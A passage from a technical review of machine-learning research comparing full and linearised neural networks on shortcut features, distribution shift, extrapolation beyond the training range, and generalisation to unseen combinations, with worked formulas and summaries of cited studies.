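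A shortcut can also dominate because it is common. Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, study linear networks on data that form clusters, where most examples belong to clusters that share the shortcut. Directions associated with larger clusters have larger kernel eigenvalues, so the network learns them faster. They also keep more influence after training. If the cluster centres are perpendicular, the size of the coefficient for cluster k is

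πₖmₖ / (V + πₖmₖ²)

where πₖ is the cluster's share of the data, mₖ is the distance of its centre from zero and V is the average variance within clusters. With mₖ = 1 and V = 0.25, a cluster with 45% of the data gets a coefficient of 0.64, and one with 5% gets 0.17. If V is only 0.01, the coefficients are 0.98 and 0.83. The imbalance after training therefore depends on the examples in each cluster being spread out.

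This formula describes the best linear fit to the data regardless of how the network reaches it, so it applies to both rich and lazy training. Lim and colleagues also looked at the eigenfunctions of two-layer ReLU convolutional networks. The eigenfunctions with large eigenvalues focused on the background in Waterbirds, and on the edges of the face or the background rather than the hair in CelebA.

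*Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) gives a similar account for lazy networks. If separate sets of weights process the core feature and the shortcut, the tangent kernel is the sum of a kernel for the core feature and a kernel for the shortcut. The network then learns faster along whichever feature co-occurs more often with the label.

These results weaken the claim that feature learning causes shortcut reliance, but they are compatible with the experiments of George and colleagues. In those experiments, near-linear networks also learned the images that fit the shortcut before the others, though the full networks did so to a greater extent.

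### Whether full networks learn the core feature as well

The studies in the rest of this section trained only full networks, so they show how shortcuts affect rich training but not whether a linearised network would have done better.

A full network that relies on a shortcut may still have learned the core feature. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) trained ResNet-50 networks on versions of Waterbirds, starting from ImageNet weights. They tested the networks on ordinary images and on birds cut out and placed on plain grey. The table gives accuracy on the worst group, which for ordinary images is the combination of bird and background with the lowest accuracy.

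| Training images | Ordinary test images | Grey backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| Background matches the bird in 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| Background matches the bird in 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| Background matches the bird in 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |
| Grey backgrounds only | 75.2% | 95.5% |

When the background was removed, the networks trained on biased data recognised birds almost as well as the one trained without any shortcut. Kirichenko and colleagues conclude that such networks learn the core feature but give the shortcut too much weight in the last layer. To fix this, they retrain only the last layer, on a small set of images in which the shortcut doesn't predict the label. This matched or beat the best existing methods on standard shortcut benchmarks.

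ImageNet includes many birds, so these networks may have learned the core feature before they were trained on Waterbirds. Kirichenko and colleagues also trained networks from scratch on pictures made of two stacked images. The top image, a handwritten 0 or 1, was the shortcut, and the bottom image was harder and determined the label. When the shortcut was right in every training example, the networks scored 0% on the worst group of mismatched pictures. Training a new last layer still recovered the core feature with high accuracy when the bottom image was a digit or a piece of clothing, but not when it was a car or truck. When the shortcut was wrong in 1% or 5% of training examples, a new last layer recovered the core feature in all three cases.

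This is a good reply to the claim that feature learning crowds out the core feature, but it also applies to linearised networks, which could weight a useful fixed feature just as badly. A fair comparison would involve refitting both networks on the same small balanced set and testing which does better on exceptions to the shortcut.

More recent work suggests that the last layer is only part of the problem. In *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025) trained pairs of networks in parallel, one on clean data and one on data with a shortcut. The two networks shared some blocks of layers, so the researchers could measure how much each part contributed to the extra errors on clean test images. They tested four architectures on CelebA, Waterbirds and CIFAR-10 images with a digit added as a watermark.

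No single block accounted for all of the extra errors. Early layers contributed mostly by encoding the shortcut, and deeper layers mostly by losing core features that training on clean data would have given them. A linearised network can't lose features in this way, which may be an advantage of lazy training, but only if the core features are there at the start. That is more likely with pretrained weights than with random ones.

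### How a shortcut delays the core feature

A shortcut can slow a full network's learning of the core feature, even if the network eventually learns it. Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024) studied this in *Complexity Matters*, using artificial tasks in which both features are functions of inputs that are each 1 or −1. In one task, the core feature was the parity of ten inputs and the shortcut was the parity of four others. The shortcut agreed with the label in a fraction r of the training examples.

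Simpler shortcuts delayed the core feature more, and so did more reliable ones. To see why, consider a network trained with the logistic loss, in which each example affects the weights in proportion to the probability that the network gives to the wrong label. At the start, this probability is ½ for every example. Once the network has learned how reliable the shortcut is, it is 1 − r for the examples that fit the shortcut and r for the exceptions. The average over all examples is then

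r(1 − r) + (1 − r)r = 2r(1 − r)

The gradient that drives the core feature is now 4r(1 − r) times its original value of ½, which is 0.36 times for r = 0.9 and about 0.04 times for r = 0.99. This argument does not require the features to change, so a linearised network that had fitted the shortcut first would slow down in the same way.

With unlimited new examples, the networks eventually learned the core feature perfectly, even when r was 0.99, but with limited data the delay made them less robust. Qiu and colleagues also found that separate groups of neurons learned the two features, and that the shortcut neurons usually remained after the network had learned the core feature. Retraining the last layer helped mainly by reducing the weight on these neurons.

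More data doesn't always help, though. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as finding the shortest combined description of a rule and the data. When the shortcut is simpler than the core feature, more data can justify the core feature's longer description. But when the unreliable cue is more complex than the core feature, a small dataset can keep the network from learning the cue.

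LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, prove that a shortcut can keep a network from learning the core feature for as long as training would normally take. They train both layers of a ReLU network with ordinary stochastic gradient descent, without linearising the network. Each input has d entries of 1 or −1, and the label depends on whether the first two are equal, which is the XOR function. The third entry is the shortcut.

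Both features grow in proportion to their current size, much as in the quadratic model, but the shortcut gets a head start. Once the shortcut feature is large, the loss on most examples is small, which suppresses the growth of the XOR feature. After as many steps as the network would need to learn XOR without the shortcut, its accuracy is close to 100% on examples that fit the shortcut and close to 0% on exceptions. The proof requires the share of exceptions to shrink faster than 1/log d as d grows.

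In simulations with d = 100 and enough exceptions, the network did learn XOR later. LaBonte and Muthukumar explain that, with enough exceptions, the shortcut can grow larger than its reliability justifies, which makes it shrink and lets the XOR feature grow. The theorem shows that rich training can do very badly when the shortcut is almost perfect, but it doesn't show that lazy training would do better. A tangent kernel at random weights usually has larger eigenvalues for linear functions than for products of inputs, so a lazy network would probably learn this shortcut first too.

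### When richer training or a stronger shortcut helps

Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025) found in *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* that networks trained with larger learning rates did better when the shortcut failed, up to the point where training became unstable. The result held across several architectures and datasets, including CelebA and Waterbirds. It is the opposite of what we would expect if moving further from the initial weights made networks rely more on shortcuts.

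Their explanation is that a large learning rate makes the network's outputs grow quickly while the network still relies on the shortcut, so it makes confident mistakes on the exceptions, the examples that the shortcut gets wrong. Suppose the output favours the shortcut's answer by k. Under the logistic loss, an example that fits the shortcut has a loss of log(1 + e^(−k)), and an exception has a loss of log(1 + e^k). The exception's loss is about 4 times as large at k = 1 and about 745 times as large at k = 5. A few exceptions can then dominate the gradient and push the network away from the shortcut.

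This seems to conflict with the learning-rate check by George and colleagues, but they tested a different task and no rate above 0.01, whereas Barsbey and colleagues illustrate their mechanism by comparing rates of 0.001 and 0.1. George and colleagues also found that smaller learning rates kept training closer to linear. If that holds here, the more robust networks were probably the less linear ones. But the learning rate affects more than richness, and very confident mistakes could also push a linearised network away from a shortcut.

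A stronger shortcut in the training data can also improve generalisation. Chou and Hoang (2026), in *When Data Imbalance Helps*, trained small transformers to tell whether the sum of five integers was odd or even. The shortcut was whether the largest integer was odd or even. They counted a run as successful if, at any check during training, it correctly classified all 2,048 test examples in which the shortcut gave the wrong answer. These are the success rates over 30 random seeds.

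| Share of training examples that fit the shortcut | One layer, one head | Two layers, two heads |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 33% | 0% |
| 70% | 7% | 43% |
| 90% | 0% | 77% |

Chou and Hoang suggest that the larger model quickly learns the shortcut, after which the examples that fit it produce almost no gradient. The exceptions then have much more influence and push part of the network towards the real rule. At the end of training with 90% agreement, the gradient from the exceptions was on average about 17 times as large as that from the other examples. In the smaller model the ratio was about 9, but the model kept relying on the shortcut, perhaps because it lacked the capacity to learn both rules.

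At 50% agreement, however, the shortcut gives no information about the label, so the larger model's failure there can't come from relying on it. The model probably never learned the parity rule from 16,384 examples. The imbalance seems to have helped it learn a hard rule at all, rather than made it less dependent on a shortcut it would otherwise have used. Some successes were also temporary. With a stronger penalty on large weights, 21 of the 30 larger models passed the test at some point, but 15 of those 21 later went back to the shortcut.

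The second layer's benefit also depended on the task. When Chou and Hoang replaced odd and even with remainders after division by three, a one-layer model succeeded in 50% of runs at one setting, while no two-layer model succeeded in more than 27% at any setting.

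## Whether the gap under distribution shift follows from the gap in distribution

Suppose that accuracy after a shift depended only on accuracy in distribution, and in the same way for full and linearised networks. Two networks that were equally accurate before the shift would then be equally accurate after it, and we could calculate the out-of-distribution gap from the in-distribution accuracies without testing the linearised network on shifted inputs.

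Measurements on thousands of image classifiers come surprisingly close to this pattern for some shifts. In theory, though, the pattern can fail even when both models are fixed kernels.

### The error of a fixed kernel under shift

Canatar and colleagues derived a formula for the squared error of kernel regression under a distribution shift, averaged over all training sets of size P.

The formula uses the kernel's eigenfunctions φ₁, φ₂, … and their eigenvalues η₁, η₂, …. Over the training distribution, the square of each eigenfunction averages 1, and the product of two different eigenfunctions averages 0. Write the correct rule as a₁φ₁ + a₂φ₂ + …. After training on P examples, the model has on average learned the fraction

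sᵢ = Pηᵢ / (Pηᵢ + κ)

of component i. Here κ solves κ = λ + κ(s₁ + s₂ + …)/P, where λ is the ridge penalty. Components with large eigenvalues need fewer examples.

Nothing so far depends on the test distribution. It enters through the overlap matrix O, whose entry Oᵢⱼ is the average of φᵢ(x)φⱼ(x) over the test distribution. Without a shift, O has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. A diagonal entry above 1 means that the eigenfunction has a larger mean square at test time than in training. A nonzero off-diagonal entry means that two eigenfunctions uncorrelated in training are correlated at test time.

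Let vᵢ = (1 − sᵢ)aᵢ be the part of component i that the model hasn't learned. Rearranged, the formula is

error = Σᵢⱼ vᵢOᵢⱼvⱼ + γ′/(1 − γ) × (Σᵢ vᵢ² + ε²)

where γ = Σᵢ sᵢ²/P, γ′ = Σᵢ Oᵢᵢsᵢ²/P and ε² is the variance of the noise in the training labels. The first term is the squared error of the average prediction. The second is the extra error that comes from the random choice of training set.

A shift tends to raise the error if it strengthens components the model hasn't learned, and to lower the error if it weakens them. The error can also fall if the shift introduces a correlation that makes the unlearned parts of two components cancel.

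### A case with two eigenfunctions

Suppose each input has two independent features, x₁ and x₂, with mean 0 and variance 1 in training. The correct output is x₁ + x₂, and the kernel is x₁x₁′ + 0.1x₂x₂′, so its eigenfunctions are the two features, with eigenvalues 1 and 0.1. With ten noiseless training examples and a ridge penalty of 0.86, κ is 1, and the model learns 91% of the first component and 50% of the second. The formula gives an in-distribution error of 0.29, most of it from x₂.

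If the features x₁ and x₂ have test variances t₁ and t₂ and stay uncorrelated, the error is approximately 0.03t₁ + 0.26t₂. Moving variance from x₂ to x₁ therefore reduces the error, and moving it the other way increases it.

Now compare this kernel with its mirror image, 0.1x₁x₁′ + x₂x₂′, which learns x₂ quickly and x₁ slowly.

| Test distribution | Error, kernel favouring x₁ | Error, kernel favouring x₂ |
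|---|---|---|
| Same as training | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| Variance of x₁ is 1.5, of x₂ is 0.5 | 0.18 | 0.40 |
| Variance of x₁ is 0.5, of x₂ is 1.5 | 0.40 | 0.18 |
| Both variances 1, correlation −0.8 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| Both variances 1, correlation 0.8 | 0.36 | 0.36 |

A correlation of −0.8 helps the first model because its average error on an input is 0.09x₁ + 0.5x₂, and the two terms partly cancel when the features have opposite signs.

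The two kernels have the same in-distribution error, training data and penalty. Yet the first has more than twice the error of the second after one shift, and the second has the larger error after another. In-distribution error therefore can't determine the error under shift, even among fixed kernels. This matters for full networks because their tangent kernels change as they learn features. If training changed a network's kernel from one like the first to one like the second, its in-distribution error might hardly change while its error under shift changed a lot.

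### How well the formula matched wide networks

Canatar and colleagues used the replica method from statistical physics, which isn't fully rigorous, so the experiments matter. In one experiment, they reweighted MNIST digits, using gradient descent to find test probabilities that lowered the predicted error and gradient ascent to find ones that raised it. Images that were common in the helpful test distribution tended to be rare in the harmful one.

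They then trained ReLU networks with 2,000 neurons per layer and ran kernel regression with the matching tangent kernel. The errors of both methods stayed close to the predictions for all three test distributions (helpful, harmful and unshifted) as the training set grew.

In another experiment they kept the test distribution uniform and chose the best training distribution for 30 examples. It favoured typical-looking digits, close to the centre of their class. With 30 examples it gave a lower error than uniform sampling, but a training distribution that is best for a small sample can be worse for a larger one. The theory's predictions again approximately matched the results from networks of width 2,000.

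More data can't remove every error. In a linear example with 120 input features, the correct output depended on 60, and 40 of those carried most of the weight. A model trained on inputs that varied only along those 40 could never learn the other 20. With fewer than 60 examples, it still did better than a model trained on inputs that varied along all 60, because it learned the important features faster.

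These are good tests of the formula, but Canatar and colleagues note that the formula describes neural networks only in the kernel regime. The tests don't show how a full network would behave once its features had changed substantially.

### A straight line for random features

For one family of lazy models, the error under shift follows from the error in distribution. *Covariate Shift in High-Dimensional Random Feature Regression* (Tripuraneni, Adlam and Pennington, 2021) studies a network with one hidden layer, in which the first-layer weights stay fixed at random values and the output weights are fitted by ridge regression. Like a linear probe, this model trains only the output weights, while the full linearisation trains the weights in every layer.

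The inputs are Gaussian, and the shift changes how much they vary in each direction. The target function is linear, and the training labels are noisy. The results hold in the limit where the numbers of examples, input dimensions and random features all grow in proportion.

A shift is hard or easy depending on how the ratio of test variance to training variance changes across the main directions of variation in the training inputs. If the total variance stays the same, the shift is hard when this ratio never rises as the training variance rises, so that the test inputs vary relatively more in directions that varied little in training. It is easy when the ratio never falls. Many shifts are neither, because the ratio rises over some directions and falls over others.

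With no ridge penalty and more random features N than training examples P, their solution has the form

unshifted error = A + C × P/(N − P)

shifted error = A′ + C′ × P/(N − P)

where A, C, A′ and C′ don't depend on N. The fraction P/(N − P) is 1 with twice as many features as examples, and 0.1 with eleven times as many. Eliminating it gives

shifted error = A′ − (C′/C)A + (C′/C) × unshifted error

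This is a straight line with slope C′/C. Tripuraneni and colleagues proved that the slope is at least 1 for hard shifts and at most 1 for easy ones. With a slope of 1.5, for example, a difference of 0.10 between two models' unshifted errors becomes 0.15 after the shift. When the shift is hard, adding random features therefore helps more on the shifted test than on the unshifted one. The line stays approximately straight with some ridge penalty, but not when there are fewer features than examples.

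The same pattern appeared in published accuracies of ImageNet classifiers. The slope was above 1 for a harder, greyscale version of the images and below 1 for an easier set that human labellers had agreed on.

The theorem doesn't show that full networks lie on the same line. It compares models that differ only in their number of random features, and the constants depend on the activation function and the amount of data as well as the shift. Random first-layer weights also favour no input direction in advance, so the definition of a hard shift can ignore the model. A full network can learn to favour some directions, as the two kernels in the example do, so a shift that is hard for one model may be easy for another.

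A random-feature model can learn only linear functions in this limit, so the limit also excludes the tasks where feature learning might help most. It excludes same-different tasks, for example, where the rule isn't linear and the result on new symbols depended strongly on richness.

### Thousands of image classifiers

*Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) provides the best evidence that accuracy under shift follows from accuracy in distribution. They trained about 3,000 models and made 100,000 evaluations, including some at intermediate stages of training. For each shift, they plotted every model's accuracy on the shifted test against its accuracy in distribution.

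The points often lay close to a single line. R², the share of the variation that the line explains, was 0.995 for 1,060 CIFAR-10 models on CIFAR-10.1, a newer test set built by closely following the original procedure. It was 0.990 for 790 models on images with artificial fog, and 0.984 for 162 models that classified land use in satellite images from later years.

On CIFAR-10, Miller and colleagues also tested nearest neighbours, random forests, random-feature models and support vector machines, some with Gaussian or polynomial kernels. These classical methods followed the same trend as deep networks on the reproduced test sets, even though several have fixed features. This makes it plausible that linearised networks would follow it too, but Miller and colleagues didn't test any linearised networks or tangent kernels on CIFAR-10.

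Changing the size of the model, the regularisation or the amount of training data moved models along the line, as did stopping training early. If a linearised network were also on the line, stopping the full network's training when it matched the linearised network's in-distribution accuracy would remove the gap under these shifts.

The lines are straight only after a probit transformation, which replaces each accuracy with the value that a standard normal variable falls below with that probability, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. The accuracy gap between two networks on the line can therefore be larger or smaller out of distribution than in distribution. Suppose a shift lowers every transformed accuracy by 0.5. Networks at 80% and 70% would fall to 63% and 51%, widening the gap from 10 points to 12. Networks at 30% and 20% would fall to 15% and 9%, narrowing it from 10 points to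 6.

Two networks on the accuracy line can also make different mistakes. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) compares the slope of this line with the slope of a similar line for how often pairs of networks agree. Measuring how often a full network and its linearisation agree would be useful because it needs no labels for the shifted images.

### Why the accuracies line up, and when they don't

Miller and colleagues give a simple model in which the line appears. Two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, are equally common, and each input is yμ plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in each of d dimensions. A linear classifier with weights θ has transformed accuracy θ · μ/(σ‖θ‖), where ‖θ‖ is the length of θ.

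Now let the shift multiply μ by a, add c times a random unit vector u to it, and multiply the noise by b. The new transformed accuracy is

(a/b) × old transformed accuracy + (c/(bσ)) × θ · u/‖θ‖

Since u is random and independent of θ, θ · u/‖θ‖ is usually about 1/√d in size, or 0.01 when d = 10,000. All the classifiers therefore lie near a line with slope a/b, however they were trained.

The argument fails if the shift's direction is related to what the model learned. This happens when a shortcut breaks, because two models can give the shortcut different weights. The diagonal network with two features is an extreme example, and results from early training in the CelebA and Waterbirds experiments by George and colleagues also suggest this.

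The line can also fail when the shift changes the relative amount of variation in different directions. Adding independent Gaussian noise to every pixel of CIFAR-10 images gave an R² of only 0.44. When Miller and colleagues instead added noise with the same covariance as the images, R² rose to 0.93. A likely reason is that ordinary images vary very little in some directions, so a model's weights there have little effect in distribution. Independent noise varies equally in all directions, which exposes differences in those weights. The overlap matrix describes a similar effect for kernels.

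The largest spread was in Camelyon17, where models detect tumours in tissue samples and the shifted test set comes from a hospital not included in the training data. Neural networks and random-feature models with 95% accuracy in distribution ranged from about 50% (no better than chance) to 95% at the new hospital. Averaging each model over ten training runs didn't remove the spread, and strong data augmentation only reduced it.

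Features learned from other data can also change the line. Models pretrained on ImageNet and then fine-tuned on the task stayed on the usual line for satellite images and a reproduced CIFAR-10 test set, but followed a different line when classifying animals in photographs from new camera traps. Miller and colleagues suggest that ImageNet's more varied viewpoints may help with unfamiliar camera angles, while satellite images are all taken from above.

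Better accuracy in distribution sometimes even goes with worse accuracy under shift. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) found that noisy data and nuisance features can together cause this, and proved a lower bound on a linear classifier's error under shift. A model can use nuisance features to fit wrong labels with little loss of accuracy in distribution, and then do badly when a shift makes those features matter. Near-linear networks start to memorise wrong labels earlier in training, so label noise might affect lazy and rich networks differently under shift.

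### Networks and kernels on corrupted images

Adlam, Lee and colleagues (2020) made the closest direct comparison on corrupted images in *Exploring the Uncertainty Properties of Neural Networks' Implicit Priors*. They trained fully connected and convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 and compared them with the infinite-width Gaussian processes for the same types of architecture, on clean images and on images with five levels of artificial fog. The table gives accuracy in per cent when they tuned all the networks' settings separately.

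| Test images | Fully connected network | Its Gaussian process | Convolutional network | Its Gaussian process |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 47.8 | 51.8 | 63.2 | 60.9 |
| Fog 1 | 45.8 | 49.6 | 61.7 | 59.0 |
| Fog 2 | 39.6 | 42.5 | 55.2 | 51.9 |
| Fog 3 | 33.6 | 36.3 | 48.0 | 44.5 |
| Fog 4 | 29.2 | 31.1 | 40.9 | 38.0 |
| Fog 5 | 23.2 | 25.1 | 30.1 | 28.9 |

Whichever model led on clean images kept its lead at every level of fog. The convolutional network's lead grew from 2.3 points to 3.5 at level 3, then fell to 1.2 at level 5.

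Which convolutional model scored higher depended on the tuning. With the settings chosen for the Gaussian processes, the convolutional network scored 57.6% on clean images, lower than the convolutional Gaussian process, and it also scored lower at fog levels 1 (the lightest) and 5 (the heaviest). Counting both versions of each network, the six models rank in the same order on clean images and at both fog levels.

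We would expect this if one function linked the two accuracies, but it is limited evidence. Fog is one of the shifts for which Miller and colleagues found a very precise line, so the models were unlikely to fall on different lines. The Gaussian process also isn't the linearisation of the network it was compared with. Adlam and colleagues also tested kernel regression on the full set of CIFAR-10 corruptions and found that tangent kernels were about as robust as the corresponding Gaussian-process kernels.

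The models differed much more in confidence than in accuracy. Calibration error measures the average difference between a model's confidence and its accuracy. For the separately tuned convolutional network, it was 0.27 on clean images and 0.47 in the heaviest fog, compared with 0.03 and 0.13 for the Gaussian process. Adlam and colleagues attribute the network's overconfidence partly to training, which produces a single function that fits the data, whereas the Gaussian process averages over many. A linearised network might be overconfident too, because training it also produces a single function.

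The training regime may matter more when the distribution shift consists of moving the image. A convolutional layer applies the same filters at every position, so if the image moves, the layer's activations move with it. In the infinite-width limit, this property has no effect on the output of a network without pooling. In their study of finite and infinite networks, Lee and colleagues tested its effect at finite width by cropping or translating CIFAR-10 test images.

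On shifted images, a wide convolutional network without pooling lost accuracy as fast as a fully connected network. A narrower one with a penalty on large weights was further from the kernel regime and lost accuracy much more slowly. The network with pooling was the most robust. So a network can lose some of the benefit of its architecture near the kernel regime, and this loss may be clearest on shifted images. But the two networks without pooling differed in both width and weight penalty, so the result can't be attributed to feature learning alone.

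None of the works cited here tests a full network and its own linearisation on CIFAR-10.1 or the CIFAR-10 corruptions. As a first test, one could evaluate both networks throughout training and plot their accuracy on the shifted data against their in-distribution accuracy. If the two curves overlapped for a particular shift, the out-of-distribution gap between those two networks would follow from their in-distribution accuracies.

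## Unseen combinations and inputs beyond the training range

Some test inputs, such as numbers larger than any in the training set or combinations of parts that never appeared together, lie in regions with no training data. The training labels don't determine the output there, so the prediction depends on how the model extends the rule it learned. A full network and its linearisation might extend the rule in the same way, even if both are wrong.

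### Straight lines outside the training range

Xu and colleagues proved that a two-layer, fully connected ReLU network in the kernel regime becomes linear outside the training range. As the input tv moves away from the origin in a direction v, the output's slope approaches a constant, and the gap between the slope and that constant shrinks in proportion to 1/t.

This happens because neurons stop switching on or off as t grows. At the input tv, a hidden neuron with incoming weights u and bias b computes the ReLU of t(u · v) + b. Once t is large, the sign of t(u · v) + b depends only on u · v, so the neuron stays on or stays off as t increases further, and its contribution is linear in t. If u · v and b are independent standard normal variables, 25% of the neurons switch beyond t = 1, but only about 3% switch beyond t = 10.

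Any finite ReLU network eventually becomes linear in each direction, whether or not it learned features, so what matters is how soon this happens. Xu and colleagues trained ordinary networks with various depths, widths, learning rates and batch sizes, and their predictions became linear almost immediately outside the training range. Straight lines fitted to these predictions always had an R² above 0.99.

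The networks therefore failed to extrapolate quadratic, cosine and square-root functions. With suitable settings, they did extrapolate the sum of the inputs' absolute values, which is linear in every direction from the origin.

Two models can both continue in a straight line but give different predictions. Suppose both fit x² up to x = 1, then continue with slopes of 2 and 1.8. At x = 10 they predict 19 and 17.2, while the correct answer is 100. Both are wrong by more than 80, so they look about equally bad. If the correct function had continued with a slope of 2, the first model would be exactly right and the second would still be off by 1.8.

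Xu and colleagues proved that a two-layer network in the kernel regime converges to a linear target function everywhere if the training data cover every direction from the origin. Ordinary networks also had small extrapolation error when the training data covered all directions, and much larger error when some input coordinates were always negative or one never varied.

Extrapolation also depends on architecture. Networks with tanh activations extrapolated a tanh function well but not other functions. Two-layer networks with squared activations extrapolated quadratic functions, but four-layer ones didn't. Xu and colleagues also built a task's nonlinear steps into the architecture of graph neural networks, which apply small networks to the nodes and edges of a graph. The trained parts then had to learn only linear functions, and the networks could handle larger graphs than those in training.

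Adding a single layer normalisation, which rescales a layer's activations to a standard size, can change how a network extrapolates in both regimes. In *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025) proved that for infinitely wide ReLU networks without it, some training sets lead to predictions that grow without limit. With one layer normalisation anywhere in the network, the prediction averaged over initial weights stays bounded for every input.

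Real networks with two layers of 128 neurons behaved the same way. Those without layer normalisation roughly continued the trend at the edge of the data, while the outputs of those with it soon levelled off. But the guarantee that outputs stay bounded depends on kernel training. Ziomek and colleagues show that networks with layer normalisation can reach the lowest possible training loss and still have arbitrarily large outputs away from the training data, so the guarantee wouldn't necessarily hold for a network in the rich regime.

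Full networks don't always continue a trend beyond the training range. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2024) tested image and text models on eight datasets with several kinds of shift in *Deep Neural Networks Tend to Extrapolate Predictably*. As the inputs became less like the training data, the predictions usually moved towards a constant, close to the best single prediction one could make without seeing the input. For a classifier, that prediction gives each class a probability equal to its frequency in the training data.

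This is compatible with the straight-line result, which concerns inputs made ever larger rather than rotated digits or corrupted photographs. Kang and colleagues trace the effect to the later layers, whose trained weights respond to only a few directions. Unfamiliar inputs have less of their activation in those directions, so the signal shrinks and the constant bias terms dominate. A linearised network can also return to a default. When an input has zero kernel similarity to the training data, the network gives the same output as before training, which needn't match the class frequencies. Kang and colleagues didn't test linearised networks, but their explanation relies on learned weights, so the two kinds of model could well differ here.

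### The lowest-degree function that fits

Logic tasks give a cleaner test because we can list every function that fits the training data. In *Generalization on the Unseen, Logic Reasoning and Degree Curriculum*, Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2023) used inputs made of bits equal to 1 or −1. They trained models on all the inputs in one part of the domain and tested them on the rest.

Every function of such bits is a weighted sum of products of bits, and the degree of a product is the number of bits in it. The minimum-degree interpolator is the function that fits the training data with the least possible weight on the highest-degree products, then on the next highest, and so on.

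For example, suppose the correct rule is x₁x₂ but x₁ is always 1 in training. The data can't distinguish x₁x₂ from x₂, or from any mixture

(1 − a)x₂ + a x₁x₂

The minimum-degree choice is a = 0, which gives x₂. When x₁ is −1, the correct answer is −x₂ but the model predicts x₂, so it is wrong on every held-out input. The same model would be right on all of them if the correct rule were x₂.

Abbe and colleagues proved that random-feature models, which train only their output weights, tend towards this choice. With d input bits, a product of k bits has a squared size of about 1/dᵏ in the random features, so a given amount of a higher-degree product needs larger output weights. Gradient descent from zero finds the smallest weights that fit. If we ignore constant factors, it minimises

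d(1 − a)² + d²a²

and the minimum is at a = 1/(d + 1). With 15 bits, a is about 0.06 and the prediction when x₁ = −1 is about 0.88x₂. As d grows, the prediction approaches x₂. The theorem requires a rule that depends on a fixed number of bits, and an activation function that can represent every degree up to that number. For ReLU the preference for low degrees is weaker.

In experiments with 15 bits, transformers and random-feature models both learned functions very close to the minimum-degree interpolator on three tasks. In one task, the rule was again x₁x₂, and the training data had no inputs where x₁ and x₂ were both −1. The minimum-degree function is x₁ + x₂ − 1, which gives −3 on the missing combination instead of the correct value, 1.

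This is good evidence that a model with fixed features and a normally trained network can make the same mistake. But the random-feature model wasn't the transformer's own linearisation, and Abbe and colleagues didn't measure how far the transformer's kernel moved. They also found a weaker preference in two other kinds of network, a fully connected network with four hidden layers and a two-layer network scaled to learn features. Both kept part of the higher-degree term, which brought them closer to the correct rule in these tasks.

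Feature learning doesn't always weaken the preference for low-degree functions. Abbe and colleagues proved that in diagonal linear networks with a bias term, the weight on a bit that never varies in training vanishes as the initial weights shrink towards zero, which is the rich, or feature-learning, limit.

There are also exceptions that depend on the architecture and the number of bits. When the input contained only the four bits of a four-bit product, a transformer almost recovered the product although one bit had never varied in training. Adding a few irrelevant bits brought back the lower-degree answer. Another test used 16 bits and a transformer with causal attention and no positional encodings. When the rule was x₁x₂ and x₁ was fixed in training, a averaged 0.55, so the prediction for x₁ = −1 was close to zero. When x₂ was fixed instead, a was about zero.

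Generalisation also depends on how the inputs are coded. *On the Minimal Degree Bias in Generalization on the Unseen* (Pushkin, Berthier and Abbe, 2024) found that when tokens with more than two possible values are encoded as plain integers, neither random-feature models nor transformers necessarily learn the minimum-degree function.

Ma, Gordon and colleagues (2026), in *Making Transformers Logical*, added a trainable mask that steers transformers' attention towards the relevant bits in the two-bit task. Over five random seeds, ordinary transformers scored 100% on the combinations they had seen and 0% on the missing one, while transformers with the mask scored 100% on both. People who already knew the rule designed the mask, so the result shows that the architecture can favour the right answer, but not that a transformer would find it without that help.

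When Ma and colleagues built the same attention pattern into the initial weights instead, accuracy on the missing combination stayed at 0%, because training erased the pattern. A linearised transformer would keep the pattern, because its features depend only on the initial weights. It might do better than the full network here, but they didn't test one.

### What fixed features can do with new combinations

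In *When does compositional structure yield compositional generalization?*, Lippl and Stachenfeld worked out which rules a fixed kernel can extend to new combinations of components. They assume that the similarity between two inputs depends only on how many components they share, so a red circle is as similar to a red square as to a blue circle. They prove that very wide random networks preserve this property.

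Suppose each input has a colour and a shape, and write κ₀ and κ₁ for the kernel values of two inputs that share no components and one component. A new combination shares at most one component with any training example. If the initial output is zero, the prediction is therefore

κ₀C + (κ₁ − κ₀)(A + B)

where C is the sum of all the training coefficients, A is the sum for examples with the same colour, and B is the sum for examples with the same shape. Nothing in this expression depends on the colour and shape jointly, so the model can only add a value for the colour to a value for the shape. With more components, it can also use any partial combination that appeared in training.

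This rules out some simple tasks. Suppose items A, B and C belong to one class and D, E and F to another, and the model must report whether two items belong together. Someone who knows that A goes with B and B goes with C can infer that A goes with C. For a kernel model, let f₁ and f₂ be the values it adds for the first and second item, with a positive total meaning "same class". If none of the four pairs below appeared in training, it would need

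- f₁(A) + f₂(C) and f₁(D) + f₂(F) to be positive
- f₁(A) + f₂(F) and f₁(D) + f₂(C) to be negative

Both lines contain the same four values, so their totals are equal and can't have opposite signs. Ranking tasks don't have this problem. If A beats B and B beats C, the model can give each item a score and compare two items by subtracting one score from the other.

Lippl and Stachenfeld then trained networks with one hidden layer of 1,000 ReLU neurons on the same-class task, varying the scale of the initial weights by up to a factor of a million. Networks with large initial weights failed on new pairs, as the theory predicts, while those with very small initial weights generalised correctly. This is the clearest case of a difference between the regimes, because the architecture and the task were the same and a proof explains why the kernel fails.

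The rich networks succeeded by giving equivalent items identical weights, so a neuron that learned to respond to the pairs AB and BC also responded to AC. In a version of the task that used images of digits, a convolutional network did not generalise at all when the two digits were superimposed, but it generalised better the farther apart they were.

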